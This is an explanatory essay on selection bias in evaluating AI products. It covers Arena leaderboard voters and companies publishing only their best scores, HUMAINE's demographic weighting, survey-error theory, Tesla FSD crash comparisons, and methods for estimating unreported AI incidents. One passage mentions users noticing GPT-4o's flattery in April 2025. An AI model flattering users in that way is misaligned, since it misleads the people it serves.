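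*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that visitors select themselves twice, first by choosing to use the site and then by choosing whether to vote. Arena counted more than 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, or one vote for every eight or nine conversations, though users may not have been able to vote in some of those conversations.

*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) compares what people ask on Arena with what they ask ChatGPT. Mathematics and coding made up 25% of Arena's English-language contests in summer 2024 and 17% in mid-2025. On ChatGPT, their share fell from 12% in 2024 to 5.1% in 2025. Caoui also suspects that Arena's voters notice small differences in quality more than most people do, which would make users in general seem to care more about improvements than they do.

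The mix of requests is the easier problem to correct. Suppose model A beats model B in 62% of contests on technical requests and 48% on everything else. If 17% of requests are technical, A wins 50.4% of contests overall and ranks higher, but if only 5% are, A wins 48.7% and ranks lower. Caoui made this kind of correction when estimating how much consumers gained from better models, weighting each type of request by its share on ChatGPT.

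That correction still assumes that an AI hobbyist who asks for a recipe judges the answer as other users asking for one would. Researchers would need to know who the voters are to test this assumption or to weight the voters themselves. Arena's public data don't identify them, and one person may have voted many times, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes.

The voters also change their standards. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed at all. In 14 pairs that met often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Newcomers were harsher than earlier newcomers had been, but individual voters also became harsher over time. (The data identify a voter only by network address, which several people may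 share.)

This could explain some complaints that a chatbot has become worse, and it could also hide progress. A typical model on the site in August 2024 would have beaten one from May 2023 about 78% of the time, yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes went from 19.4% to 20.6%. Keeping the same mix of voters would not have prevented the drift, because the same people had become harder to please. Choices between two answers were much more stable, and in 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes didn't change. Chen and colleagues could also remove most of the drift by comparing against other unchanged models, which cut the average monthly rise from 1.40 percentage points to 0.19.

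### Which scores appear

Companies can bias Arena's rankings, regardless of who votes, by testing many versions of a model and publishing the score of only one. From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues sampled contests and looked for unreleased models that companies were testing under private names. They found 27 from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google.

Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result, even if every version of the model is the same. Suppose a company submits 27 identical copies of a model, and each score has a standard error of 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points too high. On the November 2026 list, 20 extra points would have moved Kimi K3 from 22nd place into the top seven.

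Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site with two identical copies of a small model from Cohere, where several of them worked. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models scored between them. LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference was within the margin of error. That is correct, but a company that always reports the higher of two such scores still gains about 6 points on average.

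The two sides disagreed more sharply about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues estimated it by simulation, but reported a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena objected that the result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It expected even that gain to fade as new votes came in, because luck in the first votes doesn't carry over to later ones. LMArena said that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as "provisional" until the released model had 2,000 new votes.

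New votes can't remove a gain that comes from real differences between versions. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, though the uncertainty in those scores was also large. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best version. But the winner is the version Arena's voters like best, and a hobbyist's favourite may not suit other users.

Companies can also train a model on what Arena's users ask and prefer. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from Arena requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tests. LMArena pointed out that an AI model, not people, judged the Arena-based test.

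Both sides had something at stake. Singh and colleagues disclosed that Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard. LMArena denied favouring anyone, saying that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. The Next Web (2026) reported that LMArena has since become a business with $100 million in annualised revenue from paid evaluations.

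Weighting addresses only the choice of voters, so even a perfectly representative group would not have stopped Meta from publishing only the best of its 27 scores. Publishing all 27 would have shown readers how much choice Meta had, but the voters would still have been hobbyists.

### Post-stratification in HUMAINE

Post-stratification means weighting groups in a sample so that their shares match known shares in the population. If group *g* makes up a share *W* of the population and has an average answer *ȳ* in the sample, the estimate for the whole population is

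$$\hat{y}=\sum_g W_g\,\bar{y}_g$$

Suppose 70% of the volunteers are under 35, compared with 30% of all users, and that 60% of the younger volunteers and 45% of the older ones choose model A. Without weighting, A wins with 55.5%. Weighting the two age groups by their shares of all users gives 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 45% = 49.5%, so A loses.

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) applied this idea to chatbots in the HUMAINE project, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain through the survey platform Prolific to compare 28 models. They divided participants by age, ethnicity and politics into overlapping groups, 10 in the US and 12 in Britain.

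Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns. They then picked an overall winner and compared the models on four narrower qualities, such as reasoning and style. Every group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, however small its share of the population. This provided enough data to estimate the preferences of small groups, and weighting could later adjust each group's influence to match its share of the population.

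The ranking model is a version of Bradley–Terry that allows for ties. It gives each chatbot a baseline skill and adjusts it for the person judging. A 60-year-old Republican's vote, for example, depends partly on how much older people and Republicans tend to favour each of the two chatbots. When a group has cast few votes, the method pulls that group's adjustments towards zero, which limits the effect of a few odd votes.

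The last step replaces the individual judge with the population. For model *i*, the adjusted skill is

$$\theta_i^{\text{pop}}=\theta_i+\frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\left(\sum_a w_a u_{i,a}+\sum_e w_e u_{i,e}+\sum_p w_p u_{i,p}\right)$$

Here *θᵢ* is the baseline skill, and the three sums cover age, ethnicity and politics. Each *u* is how much a group's liking for the model differs from the average, and each *w* is that group's share of the population. The factor 1/√3 keeps the combined adjustment on the same scale as a single adjustment.

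The formula adds the adjustments separately, so it needs only the share of each age group, ethnicity and party, not the number of people with every combination. It therefore can't represent a preference found only among, say, young conservatives. The researchers describe the weights as census shares, but neither country's census records party, so the political shares must come from another source.

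Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Below the top few, many models were too close to separate. Age affected the rankings most. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in Britain.

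Some of that movement is noise. If a group's comparisons were spread evenly over 28 models, each model would appear in only about 130 to 190, and its win rate would be uncertain by 7 to 9 percentage points either way. That is enough to move a model several places when others are nearly level with it. But noise alone would not explain why age mattered about twice as much as ethnicity or politics. A site whose voters are mostly young would probably have ranked Magistral Medium higher than the public as a whole would.

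HUMAINE's participants are volunteers too, since they signed up to Prolific and then chose this task, for £9 an hour. Paying people probably brings in some who have no strong feelings about chatbots and would never visit Arena. All three researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to such participants and benefits if AI companies decide that Arena's voters aren't good enough. That is no reason to dismiss the findings, and the company released the data on participants' judgments.

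But matching a paid panel to the census on a few traits doesn't make it typical in other ways. For *Who's Actually Using Chatbots in 2026?*, Inflection AI surveyed 1,000 Americans through Prolific, matched to the census on sex, age and region, and still judged them "a lot more tech-forward" than the country. The British survey of jailbreak users drew on the same panel and has the same weakness.

### What demographics leave out

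By June 2026 the HUMAINE project covered 51 models and 23,707 people. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* reported that age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of the differences in which qualities individuals care about and how readily they choose a winner. That seems hard to reconcile with rankings that shift by several places between groups.

A trait can explain very little of the variance in individual votes and still change a model's rating a lot. In a simple example, half of a product's users are young and half are old, and 55% of the young and 45% of the old prefer model A to its rival. Each group is 5 percentage points from the average, so age explains 0.05² ÷ 0.25 = 1% of the variance in votes and is almost useless for predicting how one person will vote. Yet a site with only young voters would put A about 35 rating points ahead of its rival, and a site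 with only old voters would put it about 35 points behind. That 70-point difference is much larger than the gap between first and 22nd place on Arena in November 2026.

Prolific makes the same argument from its own data. Some models rank three or four places higher in one country than in the other, because slight differences in how individuals vote add up over thousands of people, so weighting by demographics is worth doing.

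The other 99% could cause more bias. Prolific sorted votes by the reasoning behind them, such as whether one model seemed better in every way or won despite a weakness. For the most frequently compared pairs, a model's share of wins varied by 25 to 40 percentage points between these styles of judging. A person who has judged in one way is also more likely to do so again.

If a style of judging that favours A by 30 points more than other styles do accounts for 60% of volunteers but only 40% of all users, the volunteers' result will be 6 points too high for A. Weighting by age won't help, because the styles are almost unrelated to age. Nobody can weight by style either, because Prolific works out a person's style from their votes, and no one knows how common each style is among people who never voted. Prolific is now asking past participants about their psychology and attitudes to AI, hoping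 to find traits that predict how they judge.

### Meng's identity

Large volunteer samples can be very wrong even when taking part has only a faint connection with the answer. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed why in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018). For any sample of *n* people from a population of *N*,

$$\text{error}=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}}\times\sigma$$

The error is the sample's average answer minus the population's. The standard deviation *σ* measures how much answers vary across the whole population. *ρ* is the correlation between people's answers and whether they took part, coded as 1 for people in the sample and 0 for everyone else. The equation is exact for every sample, random or not.

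Suppose 1.5 million people own a car with some driver-assistance software, and 400 volunteer to say whether they are satisfied with it. That is roughly the number of testers in the FSD tracker's data, set against the number of cars in Tesla's free trial. Suppose also that the correlation between being satisfied and volunteering is 0.005. Then

$$0.005\times\sqrt{\frac{1{,}499{,}600}{400}}\approx 0.31$$

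so the error is about 0.31 standard deviations. If half of all owners are satisfied, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the error is about 15 percentage points. The volunteers would report 65% satisfaction.

A random sample of *m* people has a typical error of *σ*/√*m*. Setting that equal to the error above gives the number of randomly chosen people who would be as accurate as the volunteers:

$$m=\frac{n}{(N-n)\,\rho^2}=\frac{400}{1{,}499{,}600\times 0.005^2}\approx 11$$

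The correlation of 0.005 is tiny only because almost nobody takes part. In this example, about 261 of the 750,000 satisfied owners volunteer, compared with about 139 of the 750,000 dissatisfied ones, so a satisfied owner is 1.9 times as likely to volunteer. That is easy to believe of people who like their car. Meng found a correlation of about this size, but negative, for Trump voters in a large survey before the 2016 US election. With that correlation, a sample of 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

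Recruiting more volunteers may not help. If ten times as many owners join but satisfied owners are still 1.9 times as likely to join, the correlation rises to about 0.016 and the error stays at 15 points. The estimate improves only if the new recruits are less skewed toward satisfied owners than the old ones, for instance because the survey reached people who had ignored it before.

The identity also shows what weighting has to achieve. After post-stratification with correct population shares, the remaining error is

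$$\sum_g W_g\,\rho_g\sqrt{\frac{N_g-n_g}{n_g}}\,\sigma_g$$

which is each group's own error multiplied by its share of the population. Weighting fixes the sizes of the groups and does nothing to the errors within them. To be sure of success, taking part must be unrelated to the answer within every group. Errors in different groups could cancel by luck, but if volunteers are more satisfied than other owners at every age, they will add up.

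### A success and a failure

In the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election, Microsoft's Xbox gaming service let players say how they would vote. *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang and colleagues, 2015) used answers from about 346,000 people. Men made up 93% of respondents but 47% of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of respondents but 19% of voters. The raw answers pointed to a large win for Mitt Romney, but Barack Obama won with about 52% of the two-party vote.

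The researchers divided voters by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and how they had voted in 2008. This produced 176,256 groups, many with few players or none, so the researchers could not simply average the responses in each group. Instead, they used a statistical model to estimate each group's vote from those of similar groups, then weighted the estimates with data from the 2008 exit polls. On the day before the election, the resulting state estimates were off by an average of 2.5 percentage points.

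The respondents differed from the electorate most obviously in age and sex, but adjusting for party and past vote probably did more to correct the bias. Two people with the same party, ideology and 2008 vote will usually vote the same way again, so within such a group, those who answered a poll on a games console would vote much like those who didn't.

The large sample also helped because weighting reduces precision. With women making up 7% of the sample but 53% of voters, each woman had to count for about 15 times as much as each man. Weighting by sex alone makes the sample only as precise as an unweighted one about 24% its size. That is still about 81,000 people for the Xbox sample, but about 94 for a group of 400 enthusiasts with the same imbalance.

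Surveys of vaccination in 2021 show how weighting can fail even with large samples. A survey by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week, and the US Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey collected about 75,000 every two weeks. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley et al., 2021) compared both with official counts of vaccinated adults. In May 2021, the Facebook survey overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points and Household Pulse by 14. A poll by Axios and Ipsos, with about 1,000 responses a week from a randomly recruited panel, was close to the official figure.

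With 250,000 responses, the Facebook survey would have given a result within about 0.2 percentage points of the true figure if chance had been the only source of error. But Bradley's team calculated that the survey was at one stage no more accurate than a random sample of about 10 people.

Both large surveys invited random samples, but only a small minority replied. The Facebook survey weighted its responses by age and sex but not by education or race. Household Pulse weighted by all four and was almost as wrong. People who trust official institutions may be more likely both to answer a survey and to get vaccinated, but neither survey weighted by trust. They also had no equivalent of the 2008 vote, a past choice that could serve as a proxy for the answer and whose share in the population was known.

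### Traits a survey of AI users would need

Evidence from AI enthusiasts looks more like the vaccine surveys than the Xbox poll. Loyalty, skill and owning shares can each affect both whether people take part and what they report, and age and sex are weak predictors of all three.

Suppose, for example, that half of the owners in one age group are loyal to the brand. Of the loyal owners, 90% say the software is safe, compared with 50% of the others, so the figure for the whole group is 70%. If loyal owners are twice as likely to volunteer, they make up two thirds of the volunteers, and the figure among volunteers is about 77%. Weighting by age leaves it at 77%. Weighting by loyalty brings it back to 70%, if someone has measured loyalty and knows how common it is among all owners.

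Skilled people volunteer because testing interests them, and they also get different results from other users. Examples include programmers who write careful instructions and the airline pilot among Tesla's testers. Shareholders have a financial reason to follow the product, join the test and share good news. Weighting would have to account for skill, share ownership and several other traits.

| Trait | How it can distort the result | Where the true share could come from |
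|---|---|---|
| Length and frequency of use | Heavy users volunteer more and have learned to avoid faults | Company records |
| Version, hardware and subscription | Enthusiasts often have the newest or strongest version | Company records |
| Roads driven or tasks attempted | Some seek out hard cases, others stick to easy ones | Company records or a random survey |
| Relevant skill | Experts get better results and notice more faults | Random survey |
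| Shares, referral income or a job at the company | A good verdict may earn them money | Random survey |
| Opinion of the company before first use | Supporters join more readily and forgive more | Random survey of new customers |
| Time spent in forums or watching reviewers | They hear about the study and repeat what they have read | Random survey |

The survey has to measure people's opinion of the software before they use it. Their later opinion depends partly on how well it worked for them, so weighting by that opinion would partly adjust away what the survey is trying to measure. The Xbox researchers avoided this by weighting by how respondents had voted four years earlier.

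Even weighting on a full set of traits can't correct for people who are missing because of what they would have reported, such as drivers who gave up on the software after a frightening mistake. It also can't represent a group with no volunteers. If nobody who cancelled a subscription takes part, weighting can't supply their reasons for leaving.

### Reference samples

No census gives the true proportions for most of the traits in the table, so they have to come from a reference sample, which is drawn by a known random procedure. A company could pick 1,000 names at random from its customer list and ask each person about skill, shares and earlier opinions. If everyone replied, each estimated proportion would be accurate to within about 3 percentage points. Many would not reply, as the vaccine surveys show, so the company would have to follow up by phone or pay them to respond.

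An outsider has no customer list and must find users through a survey of the general public, which is expensive for a product that few people use. The research group Epoch AI combined several waves of a 2026 survey of AI users and still had only 201 users of Claude and 221 of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Sorting 201 people into groups by all seven traits in the table would leave most groups empty.

Once researchers have a reference sample, they can ask its members the main question too. In the earlier example, 400 volunteers gave an estimate only as accurate as 11 people drawn at random would give, so even 100 randomly chosen owners who all answered would give a much better estimate of satisfaction. Volunteers remain useful for work that few randomly chosen people would agree to, such as logging every drive for months or comparing dozens of answers, and researchers can use the reference sample to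 weight the volunteers' data.

A random sample can also be used to check the weights. Researchers can ask both groups a question they did not use for weighting, such as whether they have ever reported a fault to the company, and compare the weighted volunteers' answers with the random sample's. The question should be as close as possible to the one they want to answer. If the researchers weighted by age and sex, agreement on those traits would prove nothing, because the weights force them to match. Household Pulse matched the US population on every trait in its weights, but its estimate of vaccination was still off by 14 points.

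## Estimating what volunteers leave out

Weighting adjusts the answers of people who took part, but it can't supply the incidents that nobody posted or the drives that nobody logged. Road-safety researchers, ecologists and drug regulators have dealt with similar gaps for decades, and people who study AI products can use their methods. Each method relies on an assumption about the missing data, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on that assumption.

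### Crashes with the software on and off

Tesla's cars send in most crash data automatically, so its crash figures depend much less on what owners choose to report. The company uses them to compare collisions per mile with FSD on and off. This comparison is still subject to self-selection because drivers decide when to use the software. If they turn it on for clear motorways and take the wheel in snowstorms, the miles driven with FSD will be easier than those driven without it.

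The usual remedy is an adjusted comparison, in which the analyst sorts the driving into classes with different risks, compares the two groups within each class and combines the results. Tesla's *Article 39*, an evidence page for European regulators, sorts driving by type of road. The table uses its North American figures for January to October 2025. A major collision is one that sets off an airbag or similar restraint, and it is counted as an FSD collision if the software was on at any point in the five seconds before. The comparison group is owners driving Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking.

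| Type of road | FSD miles (millions) | Major collisions with FSD | Collisions expected at the manual rate | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1,206 | 142 | 257 | 0.55 |
| Arterial | 201 | 29 | 92 | 0.31 |
| Urban collector | 423 | 162 | 321 | 0.50 |
| Local access | 82 | 49 | 82 | 0.60 |
| All | 1,912 | 382 | 752 | 0.51 |

The expected number of major collisions is the manual crash rate on each type of road multiplied by the miles Full Self-Driving (FSD) covered there, added up across road types. FSD had 49% fewer major collisions than expected from manual driving on the same mix of roads. Without this adjustment, the reduction would look like 61%, because 63% of FSD's miles were on highways, where crashes are rarer, compared with 46% of manual miles.

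The adjustment works only if, on each type of road, the miles people drive with FSD are as risky as the miles they drive themselves. Tesla acknowledges it can't check this. Its fleet data don't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the scene, such as how many unprotected turns a drive involves. Tesla describes the results as associations, not as the effect of the software.

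Tesla's figures show how large the remaining differences could be. Owners driving manually on European highways had 45% fewer major collisions per mile than those driving manually on North American highways. On North American highways, the rate with FSD was also 45% lower than with manual driving. When Tesla compared North American FSD with European manual driving on highways, the rates were equal (a ratio of 1.00). Where people drive can therefore matter as much as the claimed effect of the software, even on one type of road.

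Risk also varies within a single city. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) describes a robotaxi service in San Francisco that began testing in areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After its commercial launch, it moved to busier areas, where the expected crash rate for ordinary traffic was more than 30% above the county average. The researchers work for Waymo, which publishes its own mileage by location and wants its competitors to do the same.

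For a study of lane changes, Tesla used a closer comparison group: cars with the same hardware whose owners had also enabled FSD. Minor collisions during highway lane changes were 99% rarer with FSD, compared with a 52% reduction for all highway driving. Comparing similar owners removes some differences between drivers, but it doesn't account for differences in the situations in which they change lanes. Someone who changes lanes by hand may be dodging an obstacle or rushing to reach an exit.

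Tesla now has figures from European customers too. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard*, reports 12 collisions in 102.1 million km with FSD and 627 in 1,295.7 million km of manual driving, from April to August 2026. The FSD rate is 4.1 times lower. Adjusting for road type (highway or other) reduces the gap to 3.4 times, with a wide 95% interval of about 1.9 to 6.5 because there were only 12 FSD collisions. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but drivers' choices about when to use FSD could.

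### Tests on fixed routes

Tesla has partly answered this objection by testing FSD on fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome. Drivers trained and certified by Tesla made 611 runs with FSD on between June and November 2025. Each run contained about 380 short tests, such as going through a roundabout or a crosswalk. FSD failed a test if the driver had to take over to stay safe or to avoid breaking a traffic law.

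Tesla reports no safety-critical events and a pass rate of at least 92% for every kind of test. Overall, FSD passed about 99% of 233,000 tests. But the 2,267 failures occurred in about 22,900 km of driving, or about one every 10 km. There may have been fewer takeovers than failures, since one takeover at a traffic light could also count as a failure at the intersection.

A fixed route removes the driver's choice of when to switch the software on. But Tesla gives no results for people driving the same routes manually, so the tests can't show whether FSD is safer than a person. The absence of crashes doesn't show this either, because European customers driving manually off the highway would, on average, cover the whole test distance more than 60 times for each collision. Tesla's European test fleet also had no collisions in about a million miles with FSD, but its trained drivers had none in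 nearly two million miles of manual driving.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, used its own tests as well as Tesla's when it approved the system in April 2026. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs of its own and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. RDW's data experts also reviewed Tesla's statistics. RDW concluded that the system was at least as safe as other driver-assistance systems, but its explanation gives no crash rates. RDW now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of annually. The European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026) reports that EU countries may vote on wider approval on 15 December 2026 and that Tesla has renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving.

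### Objections from independent researchers

Some objections concern Tesla's comparisons with the average American car. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, a review of the company's November 2025 safety report, Philip Koopman pointed out that the average car is more than 12 years old and often lacks modern safety features. FSD went about 5.9 times as far between major collisions as the average car, but only 1.8 times as far as Teslas with active safety features.

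The two sides of the comparison also count different crashes. For its own cars, Tesla counts crashes that set off an airbag or similar restraint. For the national average, it says it uses crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing, which can happen without an airbag going off. Electrek says Reuters found that an error in this comparison had inflated the claimed safety level by a factor of three. Reuters reported in *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) that Tesla had given its safety statistics to officials in Sweden and the Netherlands. Ten of the eleven researchers Reuters consulted said the statistics did not amount to a safety analysis, according to newmobility.news (2026).

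These errors don't affect the table above, which compares Teslas with Teslas, but some of Koopman's other points apply to it. Owners who pay for FSD may be more careful drivers or live near better roads. FSD reportedly shuts off in sun glare, so those dangerous miles are counted as manual driving. The worst crashes can destroy the equipment that would report them. Koopman thought a fair comparison might or might not show that FSD was more dangerous.

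Noah Goodall, a civil engineer, found a different problem in Tesla's older Autopilot statistics. In January 2023, Tesla revised several years of its published crash rates. Goodall compared the revised rates with archived copies of the originals in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (2024). In the original figures for early 2021, Teslas had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot, 48.8 without it but with active safety features, and 102.2 with neither. The revision merged the two groups without Autopilot and gave their combined rate as 101.6.

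That combined rate makes sense only if owners did almost all their manual driving without active safety features. But Teslas turn on automatic emergency braking by default at the start of every drive. The revision raised Autopilot's apparent advantage over manual driving with safety features from about 2 times to 4.7 times. In eight of the eleven quarters Goodall could check, the combined rate was higher than both of the rates it should have averaged. Goodall thought this was probably due to changes Tesla had acknowledged, such as removing duplicates and invalid records. It remained unclear why driving without safety features dominated the combined rate. Goodall suggested Tesla might have left out some crashes with those features on, but said nobody could draw conclusions without more information. The newer FSD figures have had more scrutiny, since Tesla says it spent several months auditing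 them with RDW.

Tesla could avoid much of the selection problem by offering free trials of FSD to randomly chosen owners and comparing all their crashes with those of the other owners, whether or not the software was on. If Tesla split 1.5 million cars evenly between the two groups and each car drove 1,000 miles a month, each group would have about 380 major collisions a month at the manual rate. If the trial group used FSD for a fifth of its miles and FSD halved the risk on those miles, that group would have about 38 fewer collisions a month. After four months, the total difference would probably be large enough to rule out chance.

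### Counting incidents that no list contains

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many fish in a second catch carry a mark. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with two lists of incidents.

Suppose that one list contains 60 robotaxi incidents, another contains 40, and 12 appear on both. The first list caught 12 of the second list's 40, or 30%. If it also caught 30% of all incidents, its 60 entries imply a total of 200:

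$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}=\frac{60\times 40}{12}=200$$

Here *n₁* and *n₂* are the lengths of the lists, and *m* is the number of incidents on both. Together the lists contain 88 different incidents, so an estimated 112 are on neither. Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain. A standard correction for small samples lowers the estimated total from 200 to about 191, with a 95% interval from roughly 118 to 265.

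The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, so that being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. Viral clips violate this assumption because the people who compile both lists will see them. Suppose that 8 of the 12 shared incidents were viral clips that were certain to appear on both lists. Setting them aside leaves 52 incidents on one list, 32 on the other and 4 on both. The estimate for ordinary incidents is then 52 × 32 / 4 = 416, and adding back the 8 viral ones gives 424. The simple formula gives less than half that total because the viral clips increase the overlap, which makes the lists look more complete than they are.

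Real lists of AI incidents overlap for this kind of reason. Dai, Raji and colleagues note in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2026) that most entries in the AI Incident Database are news events, while the OECD's incident monitor collects headlines automatically. A widely covered event will reach both. The MIT AI Risk Repository takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database, so comparing those two would be useless. Every incident in the repository is also in the database, so the formula's estimate would equal the number of incidents in the database, as if the database had missed nothing.

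Lists can also overlap too little. Owners' videos rarely show fatal crashes, and Lambert's search of local news finds mostly fatal ones. Few incidents would appear in both collections, so the estimated total would be far too high. Failing to match two entries for the same crash also inflates the total, and Tesla makes matching harder by withholding the narratives from its crash reports.

With three or more lists, an analyst can test for some kinds of dependence and adjust for them. Even then, the estimated total covers only incidents that had some chance of reaching a list, which excludes near misses that nobody noticed. Converting an estimate of 200 incidents into a rate would also require a measure of how much the systems were used.

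### Why drug-safety reports raise alarms but give no rates

Drug regulators collect reports from doctors and patients who suspect a drug caused harm. Nobody knows what share of cases goes unreported, so regulators look for disproportionate reporting, in which one reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Reports of liver injury | Reports of other reactions |
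|---|---|---|
| New drug | 30 | 970 |
| All other drugs | 500 | 49,500 |

One common measure, the reporting odds ratio, divides the odds of liver injury in one row by the odds in the other:

$$\frac{30/970}{500/49{,}500}\approx 3.1$$

Some reporting biases cancel out in this division. If people report every problem with the new drug five times as readily as problems with older ones, both numbers in its row are five times as large and the ratio stays the same. If people report liver injury more readily than headaches whatever the drug, both rows change in the same way. The analyst only has to assume that people are not especially likely to report this reaction to this drug.

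Publicity makes that assumption false. If a news story about the new drug and liver injury prompts reports of 60 cases that would otherwise have gone unreported, the ratio rises from 3.1 to 9.2, even though no more people have fallen ill. *Thyroxine* (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009) describes an extreme example from New Zealand. The makers of a thyroid medicine changed its inactive ingredients, and newspapers and television covered patients' complaints. The authorities had received 14 reports about the medicine in 30 years, then received more than 1,400 in the next 18 months.

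The ratio also doesn't measure how common the reaction is, since the 30 reports could come from ten thousand patients or ten million. A drug can even have a worse ratio because it is safer. If the new drug caused only a tenth as many other reactions, its ratio for liver injury would rise to about 31.

Agencies therefore treat a high ratio as a reason to investigate further with medical records or new studies. Dai and colleagues explain that in the United States, frequent reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination are the kind of pattern that leads to such work. A road-safety agency could similarly check whether school buses feature in a larger share of complaints about Waymo than about other robotaxis. Complaints from before September 2025 would be best, because the Atlanta video that month made people look out for Waymos near school buses.

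### A reporting system for AI

Dai and colleagues first proposed a similar system for AI, called aggregated individual reporting, in 2025. People affected by one AI system report bad experiences with it, and an administrator looks for patterns as the reports accumulate and decides which patterns will lead to which actions. The administrator could be the company that runs the AI system, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body.

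Dai and colleagues give the example of an AI tool that writes up doctors' appointments. A single wrong dose in the notes may be a one-off mistake. If many reports of wrong doses involve medicines that patients must take on a schedule, the hospital can warn its staff and tell the developer. A general list of AI incidents would be unlikely to reveal this pattern, because it mixes many systems and consists mostly of news. When Dai and colleagues wrote, they knew of no public system that collected reports about a single AI tool in mainstream use.

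Ordinary social media already reveals some faults, as it did when users noticed GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025. But Dai and colleagues point out that this fault was well suited to going viral because it affected almost everyone and was easy to turn into a funny or alarming post. Some people set out to provoke the flattery. A dull fault that affects a few hundred people would probably never spread. Dai and colleagues also concede that posts can't establish how common a problem is without data on how people use the product.

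A formal reporting system would still have trouble with coordinated complaints and silent users. The campaign to restore GPT-4o shows how quickly a few thousand committed people can fill a forum, and they could flood a complaints system just as easily. Requiring a transcript with each report would make duplicates easier to spot, but a campaign can supply genuine transcripts. Silent users are harder to deal with, since someone wrongly refused a loan by a bank's algorithm may never learn that similar applicants got one.

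Suppose one group makes up 10% of a bank's loan applicants and 25% of the people who complain of discrimination. Its members are then three times as likely as other applicants to complain (25/75 divided by 10/90). The algorithm may treat them worse, or they may be more willing to complain. If the administrator has good reason to think that they are at most 1.5 times as likely to complain about the same treatment, the remaining difference suggests that they have bad experiences at least twice as often as other applicants.

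Earlier work tested how developers could use such reports. For *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021), Cabrera, Druck and colleagues collected written descriptions of mistakes by an AI model that judged whether people in photographs wore glasses. The model was right more than 99% of the time, so its remaining faults were hard to find. One report is often enough to fix a bug in ordinary software, but an AI model makes many isolated mistakes, so developers need several similar reports to see a pattern.

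Using a program that grouped similar reports, ten AI practitioners formed theories about what caused the model's errors. The reports alone could not confirm these theories, so the practitioners tested them on other pictures, including altered ones. Training the model on more pictures of the kinds they had identified improved its performance.

### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

An analyst can also calculate the range of possible results without assuming anything about the people who didn't respond. Suppose that 30% of a product's users answer a survey and 90% of them are satisfied. Satisfied respondents then make up 27% of all users, and dissatisfied respondents 3%. Nothing is known about the other 70%, so the true share of satisfied users could be anywhere from 27%, if none of them are satisfied, to 97%, if all of them are.

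These bounds assume only that the people who answered told the truth, but they are too wide for most purposes. More answers from the same 30% of users wouldn't narrow them.

An assumption about the reporting ratio can narrow them. Here the ratio, *R*, is the chance that a dissatisfied user answers divided by the chance that a satisfied one does. The odds of dissatisfaction among respondents are 1 to 9, and dividing them by *R* gives the odds among all users. The share of satisfied users is therefore

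$$\frac{9R}{9R+1}$$

| Reporting ratio | Share of all users who are satisfied |
|---|---|
| 2 (dissatisfied users twice as likely to answer) | 95% |
| 1 (equally likely) | 90% |
| 1/2 | 82% |
| 1/3 | 75% |
| 1/9 | 50% |

If the ratio lies between 1/3 and 2, the true share lies between 75% and 95%. Readers who reject that range can recalculate with another. The analyst should choose the range before seeing the answers and explain the choice. The ratio was about 2 for Karaman's hotel guests, but it would more plausibly be below 1 in a survey of people who waited months for a beta.

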